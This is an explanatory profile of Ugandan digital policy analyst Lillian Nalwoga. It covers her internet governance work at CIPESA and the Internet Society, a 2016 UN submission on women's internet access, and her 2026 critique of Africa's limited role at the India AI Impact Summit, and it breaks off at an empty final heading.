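# Lillian Nalwoga: her work in internet governance and her views on AI policy in Africa

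## Who is Lillian Nalwoga, and what has she done at CIPESA?

Lillian Nalwoga is a Ugandan digital policy analyst. Since 2007 she has worked at the Collaboration on International ICT Policy for East and Southern Africa (CIPESA), a Kampala organisation that does research and advocacy on information and communication technology (ICT). She is now a programme manager there. She has also led the Uganda Chapter of the Internet Society, chaired the committee that plans the African Internet Governance Forum, and joined the board of an international group whose members include Google, Meta and Microsoft. In 2026 she wrote about Africa's place in the governance of artificial intelligence, but most of her documented work concerns older problems, chiefly the price of internet access and the state's power to cut it off.

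Internet governance is the body of rules, standards and decisions that shape how the internet runs and how people use it. No single authority makes them. Engineers agree on technical standards, parliaments pass laws on intercepting messages, and phone companies set the price of a data bundle. Much of the field therefore works through multistakeholder processes, in which governments, companies, technical experts, academics and civil society take part. Governments at the United Nations endorsed this approach again in December 2025, according to the Internet Society's *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF*.

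Digital rights are existing human rights, such as free expression, privacy and access to information, as they apply online. CIPESA and Small Media's *Digital Rights in Uganda, UPR Submission, Session 40*, a 2021 paper for the United Nations, starts from the principle that these freedoms deserve the same protection online as offline.

CIPESA studies how African governments regulate technology and presses them to respect such rights. It also hosts the Forum on Internet Freedom in Africa and coordinates a network on technology and democracy in East Africa, as the Global Network Initiative noted when CIPESA joined. The Initiative brings together companies, civil society groups, academics and investors to work on free expression and privacy. The Internet Society is a global membership organisation with national chapters. The Internet Society Foundation, which supports its work, describes the Society's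 goal as an open, globally connected, secure and trustworthy internet. Nalwoga has worked in both CIPESA and the Society's Uganda Chapter, which are separate organisations.

### Education and posts

Nalwoga has a bachelor's degree in development studies from Makerere University in Kampala and a master's in Digital Media and Society from Uppsala University in Sweden. CIPESA's staff biography, *Lillian Nalwoga*, lists both degrees without years. She probably finished the master's between 2014 and 2018. It is missing from the biography that the Association for Progressive Communications (APC) published when she joined its board in June 2014, but it appears in re:publica's *Lillian Nalwoga*, a speaker's biography for a 2018 conference in Accra.

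Her published biographies differ on a third qualification, in management. APC's 2014 biography and an early version of the Internet Governance Forum's *Nalwoga, Lilian* list a master's degree from the Uganda Management Institute. re:publica's biography and the later version of *Nalwoga, Lilian* list a postgraduate diploma in management, while CIPESA's lists a postgraduate diploma in project management. The diploma is the safer reading because the more recent biographies agree on it and people rarely understate their own qualifications by mistake. None of the biographies names a fellowship, and several mention "advanced training in Internet studies" without naming a programme or institution.

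Nalwoga began at CIPESA as a policy officer in 2007. APC described her as a policy associate in June 2014 and a policy coordinator in 2016, and re:publica listed her as programmes manager by 2018. CIPESA's staff list still gives her title as programme manager. Only the 2007 date marks the start of a post, and she may have held the later titles for some time before these sources recorded them.

CIPESA's biography of Nalwoga is out of date. It lists seven years of experience since 2007, which suggests a date of 2014, but it also mentions a meeting she coordinated in 2015. It describes her as president of the Internet Society's Uganda Chapter, but the Uganda Internet Governance Forum's *UIGF 2026 Speakers* lists Joshua Mpairwe in that post. The later Internet Governance Forum biography lists "over 15 years' experience", which fits a start in 2007 much better.

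Outside CIPESA, Nalwoga sat on the board of APC, an international network of organisations, including CIPESA, that use technology for social justice. Her term ran from June 2014 to 21 August 2017, when the members elected a new board, according to APC's *A newly elected Board of Directors for the period 2017-2019*. re:publica's biography still listed her as a board member a year later. She now serves on the board of the Global Network Initiative, which sets the organisation's strategy and oversees its operations. The Global Network Initiative's *Board of Directors* lists her as one of three members from civil society.

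The later Internet Governance Forum biography also lists her as the internet governance expert on the technical committee of PRIDA, the Policy and Regulation Initiative for Digital Africa. PRIDA is a joint programme of the African Union, the European Union and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. It promotes affordable broadband and helps African governments build expertise in internet governance. The same biography lists a post as business development associate at eLAAB Limited and consultancies for Freedom House, the World Bank, the ITU, USAID, UNESCO, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Alliance for Affordable Internet and Clarke University in Uganda. It doesn't give the dates or subjects of the consultancies.

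### The 2016 submission on women and the internet

The best-documented case of her rights work is a paper that CIPESA and two partners sent to the United Nations in March 2016 for Uganda's second Universal Periodic Review. All UN member states undergo this review every few years. Other governments examine the state's human rights record at the Human Rights Council and make recommendations, and the state accepts some and only "notes" the rest. Civil society groups cannot make recommendations, but they can submit written evidence, which the UN human rights office (OHCHR) condenses for the reviewing governments. The office had 54 submissions to condense for Uganda's review in November 2016, according to its *Summary prepared by the Office of the United Nations High Commissioner* (2016).

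CIPESA produced *Women's Rights and the Internet in Uganda* (2016) with APC and the Women of Uganda Network (WOUGNET), which has promoted women's use of technology since 2000. The report first objects that Uganda received no recommendations about women and the internet in its previous review. Uganda had accepted general recommendations on discrimination, violence and political participation, but the three organisations found little evidence of major progress against discriminatory practices since then.

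Nalwoga made the economic argument publicly, telling APC that Ugandan women had won more seats in local and national politics while their control over economic resources stayed low, and that most of them were "not connected to the internet because they cannot afford to be". The submission, which names the organisations but no individual authors, contains nearly the same sentences. She was speaking for a joint position, and how much of the submission she drafted is not known.

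The three organisations argued that women owned less land than men and, lacking regular income and collateral, rarely got bank loans. With less money, many could not pay for an internet connection. Being offline denied them tools and opportunities, which helped to keep them poor and slowed economic growth and social development.

They took the price from a 2014 report by the Alliance for Affordable Internet, which put entry-level mobile broadband in Uganda at 18.2% of average national income per head, and at 26% for women, whose incomes the Alliance took to be 30% lower. The 26% is a calculation (18.2 divided by 0.7), not a measurement of what women spent, and it assumes that women's income was 30% below the national average. If women instead earned 30% less than men, and there were equal numbers of each, their income would be about 18% below the average and the price would be roughly 22%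 of it. Either way, a basic connection cost more than a fifth of women's average income.

The submission's other well-known figures come from a survey of poor districts of Kampala, part of a 2015 World Wide Web Foundation project. Interviewers spoke to 1,013 women and 332 men, and found that 18% of the women and 44% of the men had access to a computer. APC's article about the submission misreported these as figures for internet access. WOUGNET's *Gender gap in ICT and Online gender based violence in Uganda*, on the same survey, gives the internet figures: 21% of women and 61% of men had gone online. The submission itself gave 21% as the share of all respondents, which cannot be right if 61% of the men had gone online, since the combined share would then be about 31%. The corrected gap is wider than the one APC reported, so APC's mistake weakened the organisations' case.

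Neither set of numbers proves that cost was the reason. The three organisations described other obstacles and called illiteracy one of the most pressing. Basic literacy was 82% among men and 64% among women. Rural women often depended on telecentres, public rooms with a few shared computers, where they might face a long journey, a slow connection and a charge by the minute. Some met resistance from their families. A cheaper data bundle does little for a woman who cannot read or has no electricity. The submission includes no survey asking women why they stayed offline, so it is hard to rank price against the other obstacles. Nalwoga's sentence is best read as a judgement about the main barrier, and the price figures make it plausible.

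The submission's introduction raised three concerns. The first was access, and the second was violence against women through technology, which covered stalking, blackmail and the sharing of intimate images without consent. The organisations accused the state of making this violence worse through Uganda's Anti-Pornography Act of 2014, which they said had served to harass women whose pictures were leaked while the people who leaked them went unpunished. According to WOUGNET's figures from the 2015 project, 45% of the Ugandan women who responded reported threats or bullying online in the previous two years, against 8% of the men.

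The third concern was the small number of women in the bodies that make technology policy. APC's later summary includes this under access and lists network disruption third, because the submission also has a section on the government's blocking of social media during the 2016 election.

The organisations made twelve recommendations to the government. To improve access, they asked for measures to cut the cost of data bundles, scholarships for girls, more female teachers, and special hours at internet centres for women to learn the technology. They also wanted more women in policy-making and an inquiry into online violence that might lead to new law and police training. Several recommendations were meant to protect everyone. These asked the government to pass the Privacy and Data Protection Bill of 2014, bring the law on intercepting communications into line with human rights commitments, and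 restrict online expression only under clearly defined criteria. The recommendation on price is thin given how much Nalwoga stressed affordability. It does not specify whether the government should lower taxes, subsidise users or regulate what companies charge.

The review gave them little of what they had asked for. According to CIPESA and Small Media's paper for the following review, Uganda received 226 recommendations and accepted 148, and only one of the 226 related to the internet. Parliament passed a data protection law in 2019, but nothing shows that the submission led to it. Instead of making internet use cheaper, the government charged people 200 shillings, about five US cents, for access to social media from July 2018 to June 2021.

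### The gap since then

All the figures in the submission date from 2015 or before. The most recent official figures, in the Uganda Bureau of Statistics' *National Population and Housing Census 2024* (2024), put internet use at 10.6% of males and 7.6% of females. Worldwide, 77% of men and 71% of women are online, according to the ITU's *Data show a lack of progress in closing the gender gap in Internet use* (2025). The ITU divides the female percentage by the male one and counts a result between 0.98 and 1.02 as parity. The Ugandan census figures give a result of about 0.72.

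| Measure | Women | Men | Women's rate divided by men's | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer access, poor districts of Kampala, 2015 report | 18% | 44% | 0.41 | WOUGNET |
| Internet use, same survey | 21% | 61% | 0.34 | WOUGNET |
| Internet use, Uganda, 2024 | 7.6% | 10.6% | 0.72 | Uganda Bureau of Statistics |
| Mobile phone ownership (age 10 and over), Uganda, 2024 | 40.7% | 46.4% | 0.88 | Uganda Bureau of Statistics |
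| Internet use, world, 2025 | 71% | 77% | 0.92 | ITU |

The rows for Kampala and for the whole country do not form a trend, because the Kampala survey covered only a few poor districts and the census covered everyone. The census rate may also be too low. GSMA, the association of mobile operators, counts 11.46 million mobile internet users in Uganda, which it gives as 22% of the population and 48% of adults. That is more than twice the census rate. GSMA does not split its count by sex, so the census is still the better guide to the gap between men and women. If the census missed similar proportions of both, the ratio of 0.72 would still hold.

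That ratio is lower than the one for owning a phone, so the device alone does not explain why fewer women are online. Recent accounts still cite cost. Research ICT Africa's *Bridging the gender digital divide*, a qualitative study of Ugandan girls, teachers, health workers and women's collectives, lists high data costs alongside poor infrastructure, weak digital skills and patriarchal norms. GSMA blames the price of basic smartphones, unreliable energy and taxes on the sector, though its members have an interest in lowering those taxes. Nalwoga's 2016 point about affordability still holds as part of the explanation, but these accounts include causes that her sentence left out.

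### Shutdowns and the reports on internet freedom

CIPESA has done its rights work under a government that repeatedly restricts the internet at elections. In February 2016, a month before the submission, the government blocked social media and mobile money, which President Yoweri Museveni said was to stop people "telling lies". It disrupted access again at the 2021 election. Two days before the vote of 15 January 2026, the communications regulator ordered a nationwide shutdown, after officials had dismissed talk of one as false. CIPESA (2026) condemned the order as disproportionate and noted that the state had not declared an emergency. CIPESA issued that statement as an organisation, without Nalwoga's name on it.

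Nalwoga also helped edit a longer study of the same subject. *State of Internet Freedom in Uganda 2019* (Mwesigwa, 2020) traced two decades of government controls through laws, earlier studies and interviews with officials, companies, journalists and activists. CIPESA credits Daniel Mwesigwa as the main content contributor and Nalwoga as one of seven editors, but does not specify what each editor did. The study has companion reports on 13 other African countries.

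Mwesigwa found that Ugandan law grew steadily more restrictive between 1999 and 2019. A 2010 act, for example, requires phone and internet companies to install equipment that lets the state intercept messages. Refusing can lead to the loss of a company's licence and up to five years in prison. The permitted grounds for interception include threats to national security, a term Mwesigwa found too vague to restrain the agencies using it. Mwesigwa also counted the price of access as a matter of internet freedom, since people who cannot get online cannot exercise their rights there. A gigabyte of data cost up to 16.2% of an average Ugandan's monthly income, compared with 9.3% across sub-Saharan Africa.

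## What part has she played in the Internet Society and the internet governance forums?

The price of data and the freedom to go online are also regular subjects at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly United Nations meeting on internet policy that makes no binding decisions. Nalwoga has spent much of her career organising the smaller forums that contribute to it. Uganda has held its own forum since 2006, according to the Internet Society's *Uganda Internet Governance Forum (UIGF)* (2024), and East Africa has held one since 2008.

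The Ugandan forum reports to the East African one, which contributes to the African IGF, which contributes to the global meeting. In September 2024, coordinators from seven countries summarised their national forums for delegates in Kampala. Anja Gengo of the UN's IGF secretariat told them that the results of the Ugandan, East African and African meetings would contribute to the global IGF in Riyadh that December, according to the East Africa Internet Governance Forum's report. The higher-level forums also shape the national agendas. Six of the seven countries had met under some version of the title "Building our multi-stakeholder digital future", which the East African and African forums also used.

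Forums at every level produce reports, often with recommendations, which governments and companies are free to ignore. A Multistakeholder Advisory Group (MAG) plans the programme of the global IGF, and a separate one plans the African IGF. Volunteers from each stakeholder group serve on the MAGs, where they choose workshops from submitted proposals and set the agenda. A MAG's chair has a say in which subjects are discussed, but no power over what governments do afterwards.

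### The Uganda Chapter

Nalwoga has done much of this work through CIPESA and the Internet Society's Uganda Chapter, which hosts the Ugandan forum. She was probably the chapter's president by 2014, because an early Internet Governance Forum biography lists her as both president and policy associate, her CIPESA title in June of that year. The Internet Society Uganda Chapter (2014) announced an election of officers for 16 May 2014, but the notice was published before the vote and doesn't include the result.

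re:publica still listed her as president in 2018, the year the government began taxing social media. The chapter published a position on the proposed tax that April and asked the government in July to reconsider, according to the Internet Society Uganda Chapter's news list. These were the chapter's positions, and the list does not name who drafted them.

Joshua Mpairwe now holds the post, but no dated record of the handover has been found. The Internet Society Uganda Chapter's *ISOCug Chapter Bio Profiles* (2020) introduced voters to three candidates for president, Mpairwe, Titus Busonga and Moses Serugo. Nalwoga was not among them. Mpairwe first appears as president in the Uganda Internet Governance Forum (2023) programme for 24 August 2023.

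Mpairwe most likely took over in the middle of 2023. The Internet Society Uganda Chapter announced that members re-elected him for a two-year term in 2025, so his previous term would have begun in 2023. The chapter's *ISOC Team* also records that Busonga served "in acting capacity" from April 2022 to May 2023, but does not name the office. Someone else may therefore have led the chapter between Nalwoga and Mpairwe.

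Her role in founding the chapter is unclear. PC Tech Magazine's *ISOC Launch the Uganda Parliamentary Internet Governance Forum to Bridge Digital Advocacy* (2025) describes her as a co-founder, and the later Internet Governance Forum biography calls her a founding director. But the chapter received its charter in June 1998, nine years before she joined CIPESA, and restarted in 2011, according to ICANN's *Internet Society (ISOC) Uganda Chapter*.

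People in the chapter seem to date its beginning from the restart. The 2020 candidate list describes Mpairwe, who finished his first degree in 2009, as a member "since its inception". oAfrica's *Snapshot of Internet Society Chapters in Africa* (2012) gives 1998 as the founding year, but oAfrica's editor later commented on the article that the chapter had recently launched. The editor listed the chapter's partners as a local tech hub, a software company, Orange Uganda and an organisation working on ICT policy in East and Southern Africa, which is almost certainly CIPESA.

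The chapter also registered as a non-profit legal entity before August 2020, and Mpairwe took part in that. "Founding director" may refer to the registration, since a registered body usually has directors. It is safest to say that Nalwoga helped restart the chapter. She did not found the one chartered in 1998.

She now represents the chapter at ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names. Groups of ordinary internet users can join ICANN's discussions through regional bodies such as AFRALO, the African one. ICANN lists Nalwoga as the chapter's primary representative from 2023, with Mpairwe and Nebert Ashaba as secondary representatives. She had done the job before. ICANN's *About ISOC Uganda*, an older, undated version of the page, names her beside Sarah Kiden.

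### From coordinator to chair

Nalwoga coordinated the East African Internet Governance Forum (IGF) in 2011 and 2015, according to CIPESA. From 2012 to 2014 she sat on the global IGF's Multistakeholder Advisory Group. She also coordinated the Ugandan forum, which her two organisations, CIPESA and the Internet Society chapter, have run together. In September 2013 they hosted it with the ICT Association of Uganda, and participants spent the day discussing affordable access and online freedoms, according to oAfrica's *Uganda Internet Governance Forum discusses the state of national internet service* (2013). She was still the Ugandan forum's convenor in April 2025.

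Her most senior post was chair of the African MAG, which she held from 2023 to 2025. The fullest account of her work there comes from an African Union session at the global IGF in Riyadh on 17 December 2024. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #8 African Union Open Forum 2024* (2024) has a machine-made summary and a transcript, both rough. The transcript labels her "Speaker 3", although the moderator had just introduced her by name, and dates her joining the MAG to 2002, before the IGF existed. She presumably said 2022.

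She told the session that the African forum had a new charter, which governs how organisers convene it. A task force of 12 had revised the old charter, and the new one took effect at the African IGF in Addis Ababa that November. She also announced an upcoming call for new MAG members. The MAG had planned the 2024 forum in a very short time, and she wanted the next group in place early enough for people to propose workshops and for members to choose among them properly. The summary reports both announcements accurately but omits this reason for an early call. Her remarks were about procedure, and other speakers gave that afternoon's AI news, including the African Union's adoption of a continental AI strategy.

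The call drew 146 nominations from 39 countries, and a committee appointed ten members under the charter, according to New Vision's *Africa IGF MAG gets new leadership*. The new group elected Alhagie Mbow, a member of the Gambian parliament, as chair for 2025 to 2027. Nalwoga stayed on the MAG as coordinator for East Africa.

### The East African forum of September 2024

Nalwoga opened the 11th East African forum in Kampala on 11 September 2024. According to the organisers' paraphrase of her speech, she praised members of the East African Legislative Assembly, the regional parliament, for trying to bring national digital policies into line with one another. She said some states already had legal frameworks while others were still working on theirs, and that Uganda and Kenya had set a standard for the rest. She wanted policies that protect human rights and encourage innovation, so that private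 companies would create jobs, especially for young people. She also asked delegates to consider climate change.

Harmonised rules protect people only if the common standard is a good one, and Uganda is an odd choice of model, given the restrictive laws described in Mwesigwa's study, which Nalwoga helped to edit. Kenya is no easier to defend, since another session at the same forum dealt with the abduction of more than 50 digital activists there. Her condition that policy must safeguard rights partly addresses this problem. The speech is also weak evidence of what she thinks of Ugandan law, because she was welcoming guests on behalf of the hosts and Uganda's ICT ministry was one of the partners.

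One of the forum's five themes was "Harnessing the power of AI for social development". Its description covered how to use AI for social good while dealing with the digital divide, ethical concerns and the future of work. The Uganda Internet Governance Forum's *UIGF 2024 report* (2025) has the same wording for the national meeting held a month earlier.

Two sessions dealt directly with AI. Speakers in the first, on human rights, wanted governments to set up regulators to oversee data collection and control the use of AI. They also called for licensing and monitoring of AI practitioners, better public reporting, and the transfer of technology from large companies to Africa. They commended Rwanda for having a national AI strategy but thought its value would depend on how the government carried it out. The licensing proposal is in tension with a complaint made in the same session, that governments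 use AI as a scapegoat and neglect free expression, because a government that cuts off the internet during elections could also use licensing to silence developers it dislikes.

The second session covered elections and public debate. Panellists described AI-generated hate images that circulated during the protests in Kenya that year. They asked for careful checks on AI products, models that protect people's data, and more training.

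Most of these calls do not name an institution to carry them out, and none has a deadline. The forum's closing summary lists harmonised policies and digital literacy as the main conclusions and does not mention AI. The report attributes none of the AI proposals to Nalwoga, and the paraphrase of her speech does not mention AI either.

### The Ugandan forums of April 2025

The Uganda Parliamentary IGF first met in 2024, according to Kayaga (2025) in *Uganda Parliamentary Internet Governance Forum Calls for Digital Policy Reforms*, an article for the Internet Society. ICANN's page dates that meeting to 1 August. On 30 April 2025, the parliamentary forum and the Uganda IGF met at the same Kampala hotel. PC Tech Magazine and the organisers' own programme both called the 2025 parliamentary meeting a launch. Kayaga's explanation is that the 2024 meeting had recommended making the forum permanent,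 and the 2025 event marked that change.

Nalwoga spoke of a future in which "all stakeholders have equal footing" in steering Uganda's digital policy. She thought the country had sound policies but "room for sharper implementation". She urged the government to make sure Uganda was represented at the forums later that year in Nairobi, Dar es Salaam and Norway. "This isn't just a Ugandan meeting," she said, because its discussions would feed into the regional and global ones.

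Participants can be on an equal footing only in the discussion, because legislators and ministers make the decisions afterwards and civil society groups have no such power. Even the discussion was not equally open that day. Nalwoga, Michael Aboneka and Beatrice Kayaga ran a two-hour session for parliamentarians on AI, data governance and digital access, which the Uganda Internet Governance Forum (2025) programme marks as invitation only. Restricting access is defensible, since legislators may admit more readily in private that they don't understand a technology. But the session overlapped with the main public panel, so the legislators in Nalwoga's session missed hearing the head of Makerere University's AI laboratory, one of the country's leading experts on the subject. The programme lists only topics, and what Nalwoga told the legislators about AI is not known.

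The politicians' speeches were more specific about AI. Sarah Opendi, who chairs the parliamentary forum, warned of deepfakes and fake profiles before the 2026 election and mentioned a proposed private member's bill to regulate AI. Another member, Rose Obinga, said that "our engagement must go beyond ceremony" and asked for steady funding and measurable results.

### Whether the forums achieve anything

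Obinga was making a common complaint about such forums, that people talk and nobody decides. Regular participants also make this complaint. In Riyadh, Wisdom Donkor, who runs an open-data foundation, asked officials for concrete plans to connect rural areas and remarked that everyone in the room seemed to come from a city. Maktar Sek of the UN Economic Commission for Africa told the session that connectivity in Africa had risen from 37% to 38% in a year. He still put the figure at 38% at the next African Union session in June 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #43 African Union Open Forum Advancing Digital Governance and Transformation* (2025).

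Defenders reply that the forums were never meant to decide. On this view they train people who will later make or influence policy, and they carry local concerns to places where governments and companies may hear them. Nalwoga has made both points. Opening an earlier Ugandan forum, she counted the training of Ugandans among its main achievements, according to the Uganda Internet Governance Forum's report. (The report calls the meeting "UIGF23", but its other dates point to 2022.)

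The training claim has some support. The Uganda School of Internet Governance, which the chapter runs alongside the forum, has more than 300 alumni and announced a sixth edition for 2026, according to the Uganda Internet Governance Forum's website. The total does not show how many were officials or what they did next. The one career that can be followed is that of Innocent Adriko, who coordinated the Ugandan youth forum in 2022 and by 2024 was speaking at the East African forum for the Internet Society Foundation. That is a real result, but he became an internet governance professional, not a ministry official.

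The evidence from Parliament is better. The organisers and legislators acted on a recommendation from the 2024 meeting, and 31 legislators came the following year. Opendi gave a good reason for attending when she said that members cannot oversee a sector they don't fully understand. Still, the result was another series of meetings, and nothing links the proposed AI bill to the forum.

The claim that the forums carry concerns upward is less well supported. In 2024 the Ugandan forum wanted to ask Parliament for lower internet taxes, a specific request close to Nalwoga's old argument about cost. The request appears in the Ugandan summary at the East African forum but not in that forum's conclusions. The general report on the African IGF that delegates heard in Riyadh consisted mostly of attendance figures and session topics. The East African organisers also printed nearly identical summaries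 for Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, including the same sentence about AI with the country's name changed, so at least one country's discussion probably went unrecorded.

The organisers have a stake in the answer. Amanda (2025) reported to members in *Internet Society Uganda Chapter Charts New Course with 2025 AGM* that the chapter receives money for hosting the Ugandan and East African forums. Kayaga argued in 2025 that the parliamentary meeting strengthened the case for renewing the global IGF. These interests don't make their account wrong, but they are a reason to look for results outside the forums.

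At the April 2025 meeting, the ICT minister promised the parliamentary forum his full support and the deputy speaker praised it. Less than nine months later, in January 2026, the government imposed an internet shutdown for the election. No forum had the authority to stop it, and there is no sign that the years of discussion made the government hesitate.

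## What does she argue about Africa and AI governance?

Nalwoga called the India AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, a missed opportunity for Africa's voice in AI governance. She made the argument under her own name in a short article, *India AI Impact Summit*, which CIPESA published on its website after the summit and before July.

The summit was the fourth, after Bletchley Park in Britain (2023), Seoul (2024) and Paris (2025). Governments at Bletchley Park focused on AI safety. Later hosts put more emphasis on economic growth and access, according to Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026). India was the first host from the Global South (roughly, the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America), and it built the agenda around development.

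### The argument

Nalwoga begins by saying that AI could add up to USD 1 trillion to Africa's economy by 2035, a figure she attributes only to "projections". She argues that African governments are already preparing. Rwanda co-chaired the summit's working group on human capital, and she credits Nigeria, Kenya, Egypt, South Africa and Ghana with AI plans or projects. In July 2024 the African Union adopted a Continental AI Strategy, which she describes as centred on Africa and on development. She lists data sovereignty (a state's control over data from its own territory), ethical frameworks and inclusive governance among its main pillars.

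Nalwoga writes that African voices were "largely absent from high-level sessions and critical decision-making forums" at the summit, although it had promised cooperation among countries of the Global South under the slogan "Welfare for all, Happiness for all". She says technology companies and delegations from richer countries dominated, while African civil society groups, academics and businesses were also sidelined. She concludes that agendas set mainly in the Global North could overshadow Africa's own, making it harder for Africa to benefit from AI and protect its citizens' interests.

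The weakest part of her argument is the claim that Africans' absence causes harm, because she does not name a decision at New Delhi that would have gone differently with more Africans present.

Nalwoga seems to have written an earlier version, which was slightly more critical. It had "rhetoric of inclusivity" where the later text has "promise", and it questioned whose vision for AI in Africa the summit was advancing. Both versions give the same figures.

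### Her figures

Her evidence is mostly a headcount, and several of the numbers are wrong. She counts two African heads of state at the summit, from Mauritius and Seychelles. *World Leaders at the India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (High Commission of India, Colombo, 2026) lists 20 leaders due to attend, including the prime minister of Mauritius and the vice-president of Seychelles. Both men arrived on 18 February, according to *Global leaders arrive in New Delhi for India AI Impact Summit 2026* (News On AIR, 2026). Neither is a head of state, so she overstates Africa's presence, and correcting the mistake helps her case.

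She also counts ministers from Rwanda, Kenya, Egypt and Togo, but not Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, the Moroccan minister responsible for digital policy. African Business' *Africa stakes its claim in the global AI race* (2026) reports that El Fallah Seghrouchni participated.

Her most important figure is her claim that only 11 African countries "out of the 92 countries that attended" endorsed the summit's declaration. But 92 is the number of endorsers, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists as 90 states, the European Union and a UN agency, the International Fund for Agricultural Development. About 118 countries took part in the summit, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI*.

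The official list also contains 12 African states, not 11: Botswana, Egypt, Ethiopia, Gambia, Kenya, Mauritius, Morocco, Mozambique, Rwanda, Senegal, Seychelles and Tanzania. The same 12 appear in the shorter list of 89 endorsers in Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), so a late signature does not explain the difference. The three countries added later were Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala.

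Her main point survives these corrections. On her own figures, African states made up about 12% of the endorsers (11 of 92), although they are about 28% of the UN's members (54 of 193). The gap is clearer when one asks how many states in each group endorsed the declaration:

| | African states | Other UN members |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the UN | 54 | 139 |
| Endorsed the New Delhi declaration | 12 | 78 |
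| Share that endorsed | 22% | 56% |

If African states had endorsed at the same rate as the rest, about 30 of them would be on the list.

### Why so few African governments endorsed

Nalwoga offers two explanations, that the organisers consulted Africans poorly or that the agenda did not match Africa's priorities.

The declaration itself shows no obvious mismatch. It treats "meaningful and affordable connectivity" as a precondition for using AI, which is close to the argument she made about Ugandan women in 2016. It also covers skills, cheaper access to AI resources and respect for national sovereignty, and its initiatives are voluntary. It does not mention human rights or control over data, though data sovereignty is one of the pillars she lists for the African strategy. Still, a government that cared about data sovereignty could have endorsed the declaration without giving up any of that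 sovereignty.

African governments may have been poorly consulted on the declaration. EU delegations had a revised draft by 10 February, nine days before the date on the declaration, according to the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). It is not known when African governments saw one. Nalwoga mentions Africa's "strategic participation in preparatory working groups", so some governments were able to contribute, though taking part in a working group on skills is different from drafting the declaration.

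She names two other constraints in the same article without connecting them to the endorsements. One is the cost of attending global meetings. Cost may well explain small delegations, but some governments paid to attend and still did not endorse. African Business reported that Uganda sent 13 people. An official from Ghana's data protection regulator praised the event in ITWeb Africa's *Global South wins hearts at India AI Impact Summit*, and Togo sent a minister, according to Nalwoga. None of the three countries is on the list of endorsers, and neither are Nigeria and South Africa, whose AI work she praises. She does not mention that her own government did not endorse.

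The other constraint, weak coordination among governments, companies and civil society, fits these cases better. Regulators, academics and company founders can't usually commit their government to an international declaration, so someone at home has to approve it in time. The African Union, which had signed the Paris declaration a year earlier, according to The Pioneer, didn't sign at New Delhi either. The EU was the only regional bloc that did.

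The summit's timing may have kept some people away. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, relay a complaint by Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, that the summit coincided with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. But Egypt, Morocco, Senegal and Gambia, which have Muslim majorities, all endorsed.

Nalwoga's "either" is too narrow, because some governments may also have decided not to bother with a non-binding text. The reasons probably differ from country to country, and it is impossible to tell which applied without the governments' own explanations.

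Endorsement is also a poor measure of influence. Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris declaration, as Research ICT Africa notes, but this did not mean they lacked influence.

### Other assessments of the summit

African Business drew nearly the opposite conclusion from some of the same facts, writing that Africa "now has a seat at the global AI table". It treated the two leaders from Mauritius and Seychelles as a sign of high-level commitment, and pointed to start-ups from Nigeria, South Africa, Zimbabwe and Zambia and to Uganda's interest in AI for health, farming, finance and public administration. This is good evidence that Africans went to New Delhi to find partners and investment, but not that they changed the declaration.

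Konstantinos Komaitis took a middle position in *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), a commentary for the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. He wrote that countries from Africa, Latin America and Asia were at "centre stage in shaping the tone", but not yet the substance. He gave no count of speakers or sessions. India's publicity fits Nalwoga's account better. The Press Information Bureau's *India, Where the AI World Assembles* (2026) describes thirteen country pavilions, with one for the whole of Africa, and quotes five European leaders and no African ones. This suggests whom the hosts wanted to showcase, though a promotional article is not a record of who spoke.

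Nalwoga's complaint about civil society has the most support. Alanoca and Okolo report Nelson's criticism that civil society groups were missing from the main discussions on the day technology executives attended. The only all-women panel came in the last session of the last day, in a distant room. DFRLab's commentary also noted the lack of strong representation for civil society and workers. Neither article shows that Africans fared worse than others, and some African groups were active there. CIPESA (2026) announced beforehand that it would take part and present its research, and Research ICT Africa held discussions with partners outside the main venue. Nalwoga describes African civil society as "sidelined" in one sentence and mentions its "absence" in the next, but "sidelined" is more accurate.

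Research ICT Africa's assessment challenges her argument most. The organisation found wider support for the declaration than at earlier summits, with 88 countries compared with 61 in Paris, but judged the commitments minimal and "operationally thin". If so, African governments lost little by not endorsing it, because the New Delhi summit produced no rules for anyone.

One reply is that summits influence what later meetings discuss. Komaitis and Hickock (2025), in *Shaping the Road to the AI Impact Summit in India*, made this case two months before the summit, calling such meetings "crucial agenda-setting spaces". New Delhi is a weak example, though. As Komaitis pointed out in March, the declaration does not mention the UN's new AI dialogue or its scientific panel, the two bodies that any agenda from New Delhi would have needed to reach.

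### Her remedies

Nalwoga wants national regulators and policymakers to become better at writing and negotiating AI policy. She wants African governments to base common negotiating positions on the African Union's strategy. She also wants support for civil society groups, so that they can supply evidence and defend rights when governments and international bodies write AI rules. CIPESA is one of these groups and stands to benefit from that support.

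The second proposal is the most developed. A small delegation cannot follow every session of a large negotiation, but several delegations with an agreed text can divide the work. A bloc of 54 states is also harder to ignore than any one of them. She made a similar case for harmonised digital policy at the East African forum in 2024. Her own region has since taken a step in this direction, with a draft AI strategy for the East African Community before ministers in November 2026, according to *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy* (Whitehead, 2026). The region was divided over the New Delhi declaration, which Kenya, Rwanda and Tanzania endorsed and Uganda did not.

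She cites two civil society efforts to support her case. The Global South Alliance, a network of 26 organisations from Africa, Asia and Latin America, wrote to the summit's organisers asking for more meaningful participation. The Global Network Initiative, on whose board she sits, co-runs MAP-AI, a project on participation in AI governance.

Komaitis and Hickock reported on a MAP-AI workshop where participants went further than Nalwoga does. The participants said that being present is not the same as taking part meaningfully, and that countries without computing power, research money and technical infrastructure cannot shape AI governance to suit their priorities. If they are right, trained regulators and a common position will not be enough. Nalwoga's remedies do not address computing power or how to pay for travel, although she lists the cost of meetings among Africa's problems. Alanoca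 and Okolo ask for financial support for participants at the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.

### The UN meetings of July 2026

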